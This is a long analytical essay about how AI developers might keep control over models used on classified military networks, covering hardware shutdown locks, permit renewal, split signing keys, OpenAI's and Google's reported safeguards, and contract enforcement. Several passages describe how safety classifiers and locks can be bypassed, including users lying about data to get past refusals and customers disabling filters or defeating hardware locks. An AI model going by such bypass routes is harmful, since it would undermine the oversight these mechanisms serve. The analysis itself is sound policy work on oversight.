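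Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would occupy about 0.5% of an NVIDIA H100, which has 80 billion. The renewal requests are a bigger problem because they would have to leave the classified network. At 16 bytes per random number, 10,000 blocks would produce 160 kilobytes per chip at every renewal. A reviewer checking outgoing files for hidden content would have little way to tell whether random numbers contained any. Petrie recognizes the general danger and lists preventing secret leaks through the blocks as a design goal.

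A chip lock also suits a model developer poorly. It stops every model on the chip, including other companies' models, but does not affect copies of the weights on other hardware. The developer usually would not hold the key either. Petrie would leave decisions to regulators and advises against leaving them to chip makers, who might fear bad publicity if they refused a customer. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) suggests that the company providing the computing power could authorize chips periodically, but acknowledges that such measures would not be perfectly secure.

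#### Why no such chip is on sale

Petrie thought in 2024 that a basic version of the lock could be added to existing chips within a year. In 2026, Ansari wrote that hardware off-switches still need research and development. He cites an estimate that chips that meter their own use would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years to get enough of them into service. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a more ambitious version, with a second processor in a tamper-proof case that could enforce many different rules, but says several technical problems remain.

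The closest commercial product may be Intel On Demand, which lets customers pay to unlock features of a processor. Ansari reports that RAND compared it with a scheme in which a chip without a current license drops to 1% of its normal speed. For a user, that is hardly better than a shutdown, because a reply that normally takes ten seconds would take almost 17 minutes.

NVIDIA publicly opposes the idea. Its security chief wrote in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that the company's chips have no kill switches and should not have them.

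Congress is not about to require a shutdown lock either. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* describes a bill that would have made the Commerce Department consider further chip controls, possibly including a kill switch. Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (June 2026) specifies that nothing in the proposed section directs the government to require a kill switch or applies to chips inside the United States. A chip-security law passed in this form would not require a lock on the military's domestic servers.

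### How long should a permit last?

A short permit lets the developer stop the model sooner, but it has to be renewed more often, which creates more chances for a renewal to fail. In a hypothetical example, a developer issues one permit at a time and is equally likely to decide to stop the model on any day. Each renewal has a 1% chance of failing by accident, perhaps because a courier is late or a file is corrupt.

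On average the developer decides halfway through a permit, so it waits half the permit's length. If each of four renewals a year has a 99% chance of succeeding, the chance of at least one outage in a year is 1 − 0.99^4, or about 4%.

| Permit length | Average wait to stop | Longest wait | Renewals a year | Yearly chance of an accidental outage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 45 days | 90 days | 4 | 4% |
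| 30 days | 15 days | 30 days | 12 | 11% |
| 7 days | 3.5 days | 7 days | 52 | 41% |
| 1 day | 12 hours | 1 day | 365 | 97% |

To lower the weekly permit's risk to the quarterly permit's 4%, the developer and the Department would have to reduce failures from 1 in 100 renewals to about 1 in 1,300.

Overlapping permits are a cheaper solution. If the developer issued a 14-day permit every week, the model would keep running after one failed renewal, because the previous permit would still have a week left. Only two failures in a row would stop it, and the chance of that happening in a given year is about 0.5%. But if the developer decided to stop renewing, the model would take 10.5 days on average to shut down, instead of 3.5. I think most customers who accepted a lock would want this version.

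The calculation assumes that each failure is independent of the last, which is least true in a war. An attack that closed a supply route for a month would block every renewal in that month, and the spare permit would add only one week. Petrie suggests permits that last for days, with satellite links or hand-carried storage devices as an emergency way to deliver them.

None of these periods is short enough for a developer to stop a single operation. Even with a one-day permit, Anthropic could not have stopped the January raid in Venezuela, because it had no way to know the raid was coming. A lock would let a developer disable a model but not observe it. Attestation does not solve this problem because, as *Resourced Authority* points out, it can show that a particular model used a certain amount of computing, but not whether the result was harmful.

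A lock would have mattered more in the months after the break between Anthropic and the Department. If the model had been on a 90-day lock and Anthropic had stopped renewing it, staff would have had at most 90 days to replace the model, instead of the 214 days they took. A developer could use a deadline like that to bargain, even if it never intended to interfere with a mission.

### Splitting the keys

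If neither side trusts the other with the only key, a license could require more than one signature. Petrie's 2024 paper suggests that a license might need approval from, say, two-thirds of a group of regulators, so that someone who stole one key could not issue licenses. Ansari compares similar proposals for approving large training runs to the two-person rule for launching nuclear weapons. He calls them speculative because no prototype exists and nobody has settled what should happen when one party fails to respond.

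Those proposals divide power among governments or regulators. The table applies the idea to a developer and a military customer. It continues the hypothetical example with 7-day permits that don't overlap, and assumes that each party independently fails to sign 1% of the time.

| Signatures needed | Can the developer stop the model alone? | Can the government keep it running alone? | Yearly chance of an accidental outage |
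|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Yes | No | 41% |
| Government | No | Yes | 41% |
| Both | Yes | No | 65% |
| Either | No | Yes | 0.5% |
| Any two of developer, government and a third party | No | No | 1.5% |

If the model needs signatures from both the developer and the government to run, the developer can stop it just as it could if it held the only key. The second signature also lets the government stop the model and protects against a stolen key, but it makes accidental shutdowns more likely. Accepting either signature makes the model very reliable but removes the developer's power to stop it.

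With three parties, the third decides whenever the two sides disagree. This is the only arrangement in the table in which neither side can decide alone, and it has few accidental outages. But the third party would need a clearance, a secure place for its key and staff who could respond at any hour. The Department would also have to trust it with a vote on whether a military system kept working.

Losing the signing keys can be worse than missing a renewal. Petrie warns that the chips would stop permanently if an attacker destroyed every copy. He recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places, but somebody has to guard each one.

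### The military's objection

A military has better reasons than most customers to refuse a lock, because its enemies want its systems to fail and a lock gives them another way to cause that. An enemy who could not get into a classified network might still be able to attack the office that signs the permits or the people who carry them. If the developer held the key, part of the military's defense would depend on the security of a private company's building.

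NVIDIA makes the general version of this argument, calling kill switches single points of failure and "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". Its main example is the Clipper Chip, an American encryption chip from 1993 that gave the government a way to read messages encrypted with it. Researchers found serious flaws in the chip, and its existence damaged public trust.

The comparison is only partly fair. The Clipper Chip gave outsiders access to private messages, while a permit check need not expose prompts or replies, so an enemy who took over the permit system could stop the model but not read anything from it. NVIDIA also has a commercial reason to oppose controls on chips, because it sells them around the world. In November 2026 Representative Bill Foster said the company had privately told him it could implement the tracking rules in the Chip Security Act, according to Newsroom America's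 *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). A trade group that includes NVIDIA had called those rules "potentially infeasible".

NVIDIA's own confidential-computing design lets a model provider stop a model from starting by withholding its decryption key. The customer knows about this control and agrees to it, which answers the complaint about secret backdoors. The complaint about single points of failure still applies, because it holds equally for a lock that everyone knows about.

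Renewals, like monitoring figures, could reveal information. If permits were based on usage, the developer would see when a command was suddenly using the model more. Fixed permits issued on a regular schedule would reveal much less.

The Department would also object on political grounds, because a developer that held the only key to a lock would have the veto that Hegseth ruled out for any vendor. The developer could not tell a court, as Anthropic did, that it had no kill switch.

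However, the Department is unlikely to object to all hardware security. The Washington think tank CNAS (2024) notes that versions of these mechanisms are already widely used in defense products. A military buyer cares about who holds the key and what happens if the key arrives late.

### Stolen and captured copies

The case for a lock is much stronger when it is meant to stop a thief. RAND's 2024 report on securing model weights warns that stolen weights would give an attacker a "nearly unrestrained ability to abuse them". The developer would lose a product that was expensive to train, and the government would lose a military advantage. An enemy could also study the copy to learn how American systems make mistakes.

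RAND's report defines five security levels, and the top two are meant to defend against attackers as capable as foreign governments. According to Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, the report strongly recommends confidential computing at those two levels when it is available. Irregular and Anthropic have also published a paper on systems that would protect both the customer's data and the model's weights.

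Encryption works best against a spy who only copies the encrypted weights from a server, because they are unusable without the key. Someone who steals the whole server also needs the key-release service to approve the machine, which staff can block as soon as they notice the theft. A captured drone is harder to protect because it may already be running with a valid key. In that case, an expiry time limits how long the model keeps working.

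A drone's permit could be timed to fit its mission. A unit might load a 48-hour permit before launch and renew it when the aircraft returned, so most failed renewals would happen on the ground, where technicians could fix them. A model on a server that staff use all day has no similar downtime between missions.

All of these protections are weaker against someone who has the hardware and plenty of time. Petrie says that his 2024 design is vulnerable to physical attacks, though these might need expensive equipment and be hard to repeat on thousands of chips. That level of protection is reasonable for export controls, which aim to stop large numbers of smuggled chips. It is less adequate for a model developer, because every machine holds the same weights and an attacker needs to extract them only once.

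The same weakness limits what a lock can do against the customer. The Department owns or controls the buildings, employs skilled engineers and could take as long as it liked to defeat the lock. Ansari argues that governance hardware should aim to reveal tampering rather than make it impossible, as international nuclear inspectors do with seals. On a classified network, though, the Department would control who could check the hardware for tampering. A lock can therefore make a customer's breach slower and more deliberate, but a developer should not count on it to stop a government that has decided to keep the model.

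The Department could protect the model against thieves without the developer holding a key. If the Department ran the key-release service on its own network, stolen files would still be useless and a stolen server would still need approval. The developer's signature would mainly help against a dishonest insider on the government's side, who could otherwise approve his own machine. The Department might reasonably accept that risk to have a model that no outside company can switch off, and the developer's weights would still be better protected.

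## What did OpenAI, Google and others keep in their agreements?

OpenAI says its agreement has more safeguards than any earlier one for AI on classified networks. It also says it runs and can update the safeguards around its models, and can check for itself whether the Department of War respects its limits. If that is right, OpenAI can do things inside a classified network that Anthropic never could. Google, by contrast, has reportedly agreed to help change its safeguards when the government asks. Neither company has published its full contract.

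### What OpenAI has disclosed

OpenAI and the Department reached their agreement on February 27, 2026, the day the Department broke with Anthropic. The main source is OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which quotes two paragraphs of the contract and describes the rest in OpenAI's own words. On March 2 OpenAI added two more clauses, both about surveillance. OpenAI lists three "red lines": no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons and no high-stakes automated decisions, such as social credit scores.

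A Freedom of Information Act lawsuit has also made some of the contract paperwork public. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages of it, many heavily redacted, including an OpenAI amendment dated February 27.

| Element | Power it would give OpenAI | What it needs on a classified network | What remains unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|
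| Cloud-only deployment | None directly, though it keeps the weights off field devices | A classified cloud region | Which clouds, and who administers the machines |
| Safety stack that OpenAI runs | Update, and perhaps disable | OpenAI staff with administrator access, or a cloud provider that installs its changes | Whether it can block a request, and whether the Department can override it |
| Classifiers that check the limits | Observe | Cleared people to read what the classifiers flag | Who sees the results |
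| Cleared engineers and researchers | Observe and update, while the Department allows it | Access to the enclave and a need to know | Their duties, and what they may report |
| "All lawful purposes" | None | Nothing | Any exceptions besides the quoted ones |
| Right to terminate | Withdraw, as a legal right | The Department's help in removing copies | The clause itself |
| Laws "as they exist today" | None, but it would stop the limits from loosening | Nothing | The words that freeze the laws |

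### Who runs the safety stack?

OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over what it calls its safety stack, the classifiers and other safeguards around its models. It says it will not supply models with the "guardrails off", and that running and updating its own classifiers will let it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines.

On a classified network, every update to a classifier has to cross the air gap, and someone with administrator access has to install it. If OpenAI's cleared staff administer their own part of the cloud, they could install an update within hours of its delivery. If a cloud provider runs the stack instead and installs updates when it chooses, OpenAI would have little more control than Anthropic had.

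OpenAI's phrase "a safety stack that we run" suggests that its own staff would be the administrators. But when Microsoft put GPT-5.2 on its Secret and Top Secret clouds in January, before the agreement, it mentioned no role for OpenAI after delivery. The arrangement may have changed since then.

In February, part of the stack was still only planned. Fortune (2026) described the technical systems as ones OpenAI "plans to build", and Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department* reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company would build safeguards. There is no public description of a finished version.

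The February 27 amendment has a section titled "System Oversight", which might settle the question, but the government blacked out all of it. The title could refer to OpenAI's oversight of the system or to the Department's. The Intercept found no such section in the documents it received about Google and xAI. This is weak evidence that their terms differ from OpenAI's, because The Intercept was still waiting for those companies' classified agreements.

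A version of OpenAI's earlier prototype contract raises doubts about how much discretion the Department meant to leave the company. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes this version, labeled P00003, which includes a request for a model with "minimal refusal rates". On February 6 both sides signed a separate document indicating that they accepted P00003. OpenAI says the released text is an earlier draft, that it rejected the clause and that the Department removed it. The Pentagon also denies that the final contract contains the clause.

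A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the released version was the signed one, then told the reporters hours later to disregard this while the Department investigated. The request had asked for final contracts only, and nothing in the release was marked as a draft. OpenAI's explanation is still plausible, since agencies sometimes release the wrong file. Even if it is right, shortly before signing the agreement the Department had asked for a model that rarely refuses, and OpenAI says the signed agreement gives the company control of the safeguards.

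### Company staff with clearances

OpenAI says that cleared engineers will work alongside the government and that cleared safety and alignment researchers will be "in the loop". The February 27 amendment confirms the engineers' role. According to The Intercept, it says that OpenAI will embed engineers to help government employees install and use the system. These engineers may work at combatant commands, the headquarters that direct American military operations.

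The engineers' stated job is to make the model useful, and nothing in the published language assigns them to check for violations. They might still notice a prohibited use, particularly if they build the software around the model. The researchers would be better placed to look for violations, but "in the loop" could mean anything from reading flagged prompts daily to attending a quarterly meeting.

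Only the Department of War could let Anthropic's cleared engineers work on a deployed model, and it would supervise their work. Anthropic's chief executive offered the engineers' continuing help during the move to other suppliers, for as long as the government permitted it (Amodei, 2026, *Where things stand with the Department of War*). OpenAI's staff presumably need the same permission, because a company cannot give its own employees a need to know. OpenAI's agreement could improve on Anthropic's position by guaranteeing a certain number of researchers access to the classifiers' results, but no published clause does so.

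Developers also learn about military work through briefings. The 2025 prototype agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI all contain an "information sharing" provision that allows the companies to receive test datasets and "appropriate briefings on DoD operational missions and threats". A developer could learn from these what the military wants from a model, but the Department chooses what to share. Despite this provision, Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude.

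### Do the written limits go beyond the law?

The contract allows the Department to use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes" and sets limits, most of which refer to existing law or policy. It bars the Department from using a model to "independently direct autonomous weapons", but only where a law, a regulation or the Department's own policy requires human control.

This clause is narrower than OpenAI's red line, which has no such condition. In *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren pointed out that no law prohibits the Department from using lethal autonomous weapons in war. The main policy on them is Directive 3000.09, which requires that people can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A Department lawyer could argue that judgment is not the same as control, and that a commander who approves a mission in advance has exercised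 enough judgment, in which case the clause would rule out very little.

The Department can also rewrite its directive. OpenAI says this would make no difference, because the contract refers to the laws and policies "as they exist today". The strongest support for this in the published text is its citation of Directive 3000.09 by date, January 25, 2023. But that citation appears in a sentence about testing, and the clause on human control refers only to "Department policy". For surveillance, the contract names statutes from 1947 and 1978 without excluding later amendments. A critic told Fortune that nothing OpenAI had released would stop the Department from changing its policies. OpenAI may be relying on wording it hasn't published.

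The clauses added on March 2 are stronger. They bar the Department from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including surveillance that uses personal data the government buys. Amodei had objected to an "all lawful uses" clause largely because the government can legally buy such data. OpenAI therefore got in writing something close to a restriction that Anthropic had lost its military business for demanding.

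The word "intentionally" in OpenAI's clause leaves a gap. A former Pentagon official who worked on military AI called it "the get out of jail free card" in an interview with The Intercept (2026). Anthropic had worried that Claude might gather more information about Americans than the user intended, which OpenAI's clause would not cover.

OpenAI also says that the Department's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, will not use its services under this agreement. Altman wrote that serving them would require "a follow-on modification" to the contract, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). But neither of the March 2 clauses mentions the agencies, and OpenAI says only that the Department "affirmed" the exclusion. Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army, told The Intercept that he doubted the exclusion was in the contract, because it would keep the tools out of urgent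 intelligence work. Carson has a conflict of interest, since he co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds.

### Does cloud-only deployment rule out autonomous weapons?

OpenAI argues that its models cannot power fully autonomous weapons because these would need "edge deployment", meaning a copy of the model on a device in the field. Some weapons do need their software on board, such as a drone that has to keep fighting while an enemy jams its radio.

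Keeping a model in the cloud does not prevent its use in an autonomous weapon, because a weapon is autonomous if it selects and attacks targets without a person stepping in, wherever the computer is. For example, a drone could photograph a vehicle and send the picture to a model on a classified cloud server, which replies in two seconds. At 20 meters per second, the drone flies 40 meters in that time, which might be too far if it is chasing a car but hardly matters if the target is a parked radar truck. If a program on the drone fires whenever the model identifies an approved target, no person makes the final decision to attack.

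A cloud model could also choose targets from satellite images before launch, and other software could send the coordinates to a missile. OpenAI says its classifiers, contract and staff add protection beyond running the model in the cloud. In these examples, they would have to provide most of it.

The contract requires thorough testing before anyone deploys AI in autonomous or semi-autonomous systems. That makes it harder to accept the argument that the cloud-only rule rules out such use, since the testing requirement would then be unnecessary. However, the requirement may only repeat existing policy.

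The rule is more useful for control over the model itself, because it keeps the model where classifiers can run and OpenAI's staff might have access.

### "Safety theater"

On the day OpenAI made its deal, Amodei criticized it in a memo to Anthropic's employees. He described safeguards like these, in military use, as "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater", according to The Decoder. He also called much of OpenAI's and the Department's messaging "straight up lies".

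Amodei argued that a model usually lacks the facts it needs to recognize a prohibited use, such as whose data it is analyzing. A user can get past a refusal by lying about the data. Amodei also wrote that Palantir had offered both companies a classifier that would supposedly block certain uses, so OpenAI was not the only company to propose a technical safeguard.

The memo leaked on March 4. Amodei apologized the next day for its tone and said it did not reflect his "careful or considered views". He had written it within hours of President Trump's order against his company, and the percentages look like an angry guess. But his argument about missing context is sound and applies to any classifier that receives only prompts and replies.

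OpenAI had already said on February 28 that other developers had weakened their safeguards for national security customers and relied mainly on usage policies, while OpenAI combined a contract with technical controls and people. TechRepublic's *Anthropic CEO Calls OpenAI's Military Messaging 'Straight Up Lies'* compares the two positions and notes OpenAI's argument that the contract pairs "lawful purposes" with explicit limits.

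OpenAI could be right that its safeguards improve on Anthropic's even if Amodei is also right that they are "20% real", because Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its two restrictions on classified networks. Cleared researchers could also supply some of the context that a classifier lacks, but only if the Department showed them its records. OpenAI has not said that the Department will do so.

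### Google's agreement on safety settings

Google reached its agreement in the last week of April 2026. Most of what is publicly known about the terms comes from The Information, a technology news site, and other outlets repeated its account. Google has confirmed that it provides AI services for national security but has not published the contract.

Google's agreement requires it to "assist in adjusting its AI safety settings and filters at the government's request", according to 9to5Google. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) contrasts this with the "full discretion" that OpenAI claims.

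"Settings and filters" normally means safeguards outside the model's weights, so the reported wording might not require Google to retrain Gemini. It also suggests that the Department needs Google's help to make the changes. If so, Google would keep some technical ability to update the system but give up much of its right to decide how.

Google's contract reportedly says that the system "should not" be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". It also says that Google has no right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making", according to eWeek's *Google's New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over 'Irreparable Damage'*. Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, which develops Gemini, spent two months trying to prevent the deal. He called the limits "aspirational language with no legal restrictions",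 according to Fortune (2026).

Turner's criticism is persuasive if the press has quoted the clauses accurately. "Should not" is weaker than the "shall not" in OpenAI's March 2 text, and the sentence about vetoes makes it harder for Google to object to a particular operation. Google can still decline work before it signs a contract. Tom's Hardware reported that in February, after an internal ethics review, Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms.

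### The eight companies announced in May

On May 1 the Department announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. xAI, which develops Grok and made its own classified deal in February, is now part of SpaceX. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that the first release named seven companies and that the Department added Oracle later the same day.

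The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* says the companies will deploy their technology at Impact Levels 6 and 7 "for lawful operational use". Level 7 presumably means systems above Secret. The document doesn't mention monitoring, updates, safety settings or vetoes.

| Company | What the company or the Department has published | What others have reported |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Selected clauses and a description of its safeguards | A redacted amendment |
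| Google | A general statement on surveillance and weapons | Help with safety settings, and no right of veto |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Lawful use | An official's statement that xAI accepted safety mechanisms |
| Oracle | Lawful use | No known terms on safeguards |
| Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia, Reflection | Lawful use | No known terms on safeguards |

According to Engadget, Jeremy Lewin, a senior official responsible for foreign assistance, wrote on X that OpenAI and xAI had agreed to "certain mutually agreed upon safety mechanisms" and that Anthropic had rejected the same compromise. He did not say what the mechanisms were or who would run them.

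The eight companies probably have very different amounts of control, because they do different jobs. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle run clouds, so they may administer machines that hold other companies' models. Nvidia makes chips and publishes open models. Reflection, a startup that Nvidia backs, had not publicly released any model when Warren wrote to Hegseth on July 6.

Warren asked Hegseth for the full contracts. She also asked whether all eight companies had the same terms and whether OpenAI's terms on May 1 still matched the February ones. The May release lists intelligence among the purposes of the new agreements, but OpenAI had said in March that intelligence agencies would need a separate deal. The two statements could be consistent, since combat units also do intelligence work, or the Department could have changed the February terms without announcing it.

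#### Which models are in classified use?

thezvi's *A Tale of Three Contracts* said in early March that OpenAI and xAI had signed agreements but that their models were not yet ready for classified networks.

By September the Department was using both ChatGPT and Grok. Emil Michael's remarks about the two models on Maven, which Vincent reported, are the clearest public evidence that they had replaced Claude in classified work. Maven is a Palantir system, so OpenAI's safety stack would have to work inside another company's platform, as Claude did. Michael did not say whether it does. He did not mention Gemini in that comparison, and there is less public evidence of its classified use.

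The Department uses GenAI.mil for unclassified work, so news about the platform can mislead readers about classified networks. ChatGPT and Grok joined Gemini there on August 31, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). Jamison (2026) reports in *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil* that both new versions are accredited at Impact Level 5, which does not cover Secret data.

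### Why did the Department accept OpenAI's safeguards?

A safety stack that OpenAI runs and updates would give the company more technical power than Anthropic ever had over Claude on classified networks. If the stack can block requests, a poorly tuned classifier could stop legitimate work during an operation. Michael accused Anthropic of having nearly the same ability, yet the Department signed with OpenAI on the day it broke with Anthropic.

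Michael's memorandum offers one explanation. According to the August order from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, he wrote that the risk rose when Anthropic insisted on terms that would "constrain the DoW beyond what is in the law". OpenAI accepted "all lawful purposes" and defined most of its limits by referring to existing law and policy, so the Department could say that it had conceded nothing to a supplier. OpenAI's published text also shows no sign of a procedure like the one Michael said Anthropic had described, in which officers would call the company for an exception.

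This explains the February text better than it explains the March 2 clauses, which restrict the use of commercially purchased data that the government may otherwise analyze legally. OpenAI says the Department already considered mass domestic surveillance illegal, so officials may have seen the new clauses as a description of the law. But they could have offered Anthropic similar wording. The remaining difference in wording was apparently small by March 4, when Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract and wrote that "we are very close here". He sent the email two days after OpenAI's amendment and one day after Hegseth signed the formal designation.

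The Department may also have more control over the stack than OpenAI's description suggests. Unless the unpublished terms forbid it, the Department could refuse an update on its own network, limit what the researchers see or tell the cloud provider to bypass a filter. Being able to switch off the safeguards would make them much easier for the Department to accept.

Timing and politics probably mattered too. The Department was about to lose the model it relied on for classified work and needed another supplier quickly. OpenAI was offering to cooperate, while Anthropic was criticizing the Department in public. The California court later found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. If officials had mainly feared a developer's technical access, OpenAI's promise to run and update software inside their networks should have worried them more than Anthropic's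 contract did.

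## What can a contract reserve, and can the developer enforce it?

A developer can reserve any right the military will agree to in a contract, including limits on use and a right to stop supplying the model. Enforcing those rights is much harder. Under the standard clauses, a developer that thinks the Department of War has broken its terms must keep supplying the model while it pursues a claim. If the developer wins, it can expect money or a ruling on what the contract means, but probably not an order for the department to stop.

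### How the military licenses commercial software

When the military acquires commercial software, it usually gets a license, and the company keeps ownership. For more than thirty years, Congress has told agencies to buy commercial products where they can. In TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), four technology associations say that under this policy, companies sell on their ordinary terms, and agencies add only the clauses that the law requires or that fit normal commercial practice. The associations have a stake in the argument because their members sell to the Department this way, but the statutes they cite do favor commercial terms.

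The Department's purchasing rules follow the same policy. Under the Department of War's *Class Deviation* (2026), in force since February 1, contracting officers (the officials who sign and manage contracts) acquire software under the license the company customarily offers the public. They can depart from that license if it conflicts with procurement law or doesn't meet users' needs. The government gets the rights in the license and must negotiate for any others. Officials may not require a company to give up rights without its agreement. The codified policy, DFARS's *227.7202-1 Policy* (2026), is nearly identical.

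These rules are in tension with Hegseth's memorandum of January 9, which required "any lawful use" language in every AI contract. The Department can follow both by refusing to buy from a company that won't agree to that language, since it doesn't have to accept a license that fails to meet its needs. But a company that offers its usual terms and declines to change them is doing what it is expected to do under the purchasing rules.

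A license can bind the government even if no official read it. CiyaSoft, a software company, sold the Army a program under a contract that contained no license terms. The company had put its terms on a paper in the shrinkwrap and on a screen that appeared during installation. According to LexBlog, a contract appeals board held that these terms could bind the Army because the contracting officer should have asked about them.

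A special military version is riskier for the developer because it may not count as commercial software. Under the rules, software is commercial if it needs "only minor modification" for the government, and officials could argue that a model like Claude Gov has changed more than that. The government's rights in noncommercial software depend largely on who paid to develop it. If both sides paid, the government usually gets "government purpose rights", which let it use and modify the software internally without restriction. Thiyagu Ramasamy, who runs Anthropic's public-sector business, said under oath that the company developed Claude Gov at its own expense, which would protect the company. A developer should settle the rights before it takes Department money to train a special version.

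It is also unclear whether model weights count as "computer software" under these rules. The definition covers programs, algorithms and related material but excludes databases, and weights are numbers rather than instructions. A careful contract would state who may copy, modify and keep the weights.

### What "any lawful use" removes

A usage policy forbids some things that the law allows. An "any lawful use" clause removes those limits, so the developer can object only to illegal uses. The clause doesn't affect terms on other subjects, such as price, resale or the number of copies. It also doesn't, on its own, give the government a right to retrain the model or receive the next version.

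Suppose an office buys location records covering 200,000 Americans and uses Claude to work out where each of them lives and worships. Anthropic would have to show that this was mass surveillance if the contract included the company's own restriction. If the contract allowed "any lawful use", Anthropic would have to show that the program was illegal, after government lawyers had already decided that it was legal, perhaps in a classified opinion that Anthropic could not read.

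By March 4, 2026, Anthropic and the Department were arguing over a few words. Emil Michael, the Department's negotiator, told Amodei in an email that they were "very close" and agreed to take the word "unlawful" out of a section on bulk collection. He asked for one other change, to replace "only as permitted under" with "in accordance with". That change could matter a great deal, because under the old wording Anthropic can ask which law permits a program, while under the new wording it is enough that no law forbids it. Anthropic's main worry about surveillance was that existing law "was not written to address" what AI makes possible, so many of the uses it feared would be allowed under the new wording but not the old.

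### When the developer is only a subcontractor

Generally, only the parties to a contract can enforce it. Because the Department used Claude through partners, Anthropic's clearest claim after a breach would be against the partner, for letting its customer do something the partner had promised to prevent.

The Department itself would be in breach only if the partner had written the same restriction into its own contract with the Department. In his risk memorandum, Michael referred to the terms of Anthropic's "existing contract with our Prime contractor", which shows that he knew there were terms but not that the Department had promised to follow them. The CiyaSoft decision would help Anthropic argue that the license bound the Department anyway, but CiyaSoft had sold its software directly to the Army rather than through a contractor.

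A subcontractor usually cannot bring its own contract claim against the government and has to persuade the prime contractor to bring one on its behalf. Anthropic would probably have to ask Palantir to accuse one of Palantir's most important customers of unlawful surveillance. If Palantir refused, Anthropic would have to choose between suing its partner and dropping the matter.

The Department has simpler options if it dislikes a subcontractor. Officials can negotiate a change to the prime contract that removes the subcontractor, as Anthropic pointed out in its brief to the D.C. Circuit.

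A developer that wants an enforceable restriction should therefore ask for a subcontract that requires the integrator to copy the restriction into the prime contract, show the developer the final wording, and bring a claim if the developer asks. A cautious integrator might agree to copy the restriction but resist having to bring a claim.

### The dispute over an "approval role"

Michael based his charge that Anthropic wanted an "approval role in the operational decision chain" on his account of what was said about calling the company for exceptions at the meeting of December 4, 2025. As an example, he wrote on social media that 15 people had heard Amodei say he would consider an exception for a missile attack that could kill millions of Americans.

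Anthropic denies that it ever asked to approve operations. Sarah Heck, its head of policy, said in a sworn declaration that the company had offered a clause stating that the license "does not grant or confer any right to control or veto" lawful operational decisions by the Department. Michael answered that Heck had not been in the room on December 4.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence that Anthropic had sought to restrict operational decisions other than through its usage policy. The court said that what Michael called an approval role was Anthropic's offer to allow exceptions.

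Both accounts of the meeting could be true. If a contract bans a use completely, an offer to consider exceptions gives the customer more freedom. But if an officer has to call Anthropic while a missile is on the way, that looks a lot like asking for permission. The parties could have solved this by listing the exceptions in advance, or by letting the Department act in an emergency and tell Anthropic afterwards.

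Anthropic's clause would have changed the consequences of a breach. Suppose the contract banned lethal autonomous warfare but denied Anthropic any veto over lawful decisions. A commander who lawfully ordered such an attack could go ahead, and Anthropic could only claim afterwards that the Department had broken the contract. The Department would have kept control of the operation but taken on some legal risk.

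The disclaimer probably wasn't the obstacle, because the Department signed an agreement with Google that reportedly uses almost the same words to say Google has no right to "control or veto" operational decisions. Anthropic wanted firm restrictions alongside the disclaimer, while Google reportedly accepted softer ones.

### What happens after a breach?

In a variation on the earlier hypothetical, an office tracks 200,000 Americans, Anthropic has a standard contract directly with the Department that forbids mass surveillance, and a newspaper reports the program.

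1. **Discovery.** Anthropic has the article but no prompts or logs. A government employee who confirmed the details of a classified program could face prosecution, so the company may never get more.
2. **Notice.** Anthropic writes to the contracting officer. If they can't settle the matter, it files a formal claim for money or for an interpretation of the contract. It has to certify any claim above $100,000.
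3. **Decision.** The contracting officer, who works for the Department, generally has 60 days to decide a claim or, if it is a large one, to say when a decision will come.
4. **Appeal.** Anthropic can go to a board of contract appeals within 90 days or to the Court of Federal Claims within 12 months. Either can take years.
5. **Remedy.** If Anthropic wins, it gets compensation or a ruling on what the restriction means.

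The ruling might be worth more to Anthropic than any damages. Damages for breach are supposed to put a company where it would have been if the customer had kept its promise, and Anthropic would probably have earned the same fee either way. The people the office tracked would have suffered most of the harm. Anthropic could ask for the price of a license that allowed surveillance, but it would have to price something it had refused to sell.

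A developer could not rely on a large contract penalty to enforce its terms. GSAM's *552.212-4 Contract Terms and Conditions* (2023), the General Services Administration's version of the standard commercial clause, makes a license term that requires the government to pay future penalties unenforceable if it would violate the Anti-Deficiency Act. That law bars agencies from committing money that Congress has not provided.

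#### The duty to keep performing

Anthropic would have to keep performing the contract while the dispute continues. The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) is the main rulebook for federal contracts. Its general clause for commercial purchases, *52.212-4 Contract Terms and Conditions* (2023), requires the contractor to "proceed diligently with performance of this contract" until the dispute is finally resolved. The separate disputes clause, FindLaw's *52.233-1 Disputes*, also requires the contractor to comply with any decision of the contracting officer. Trope notes that commercial contracts seldom contain such a duty.

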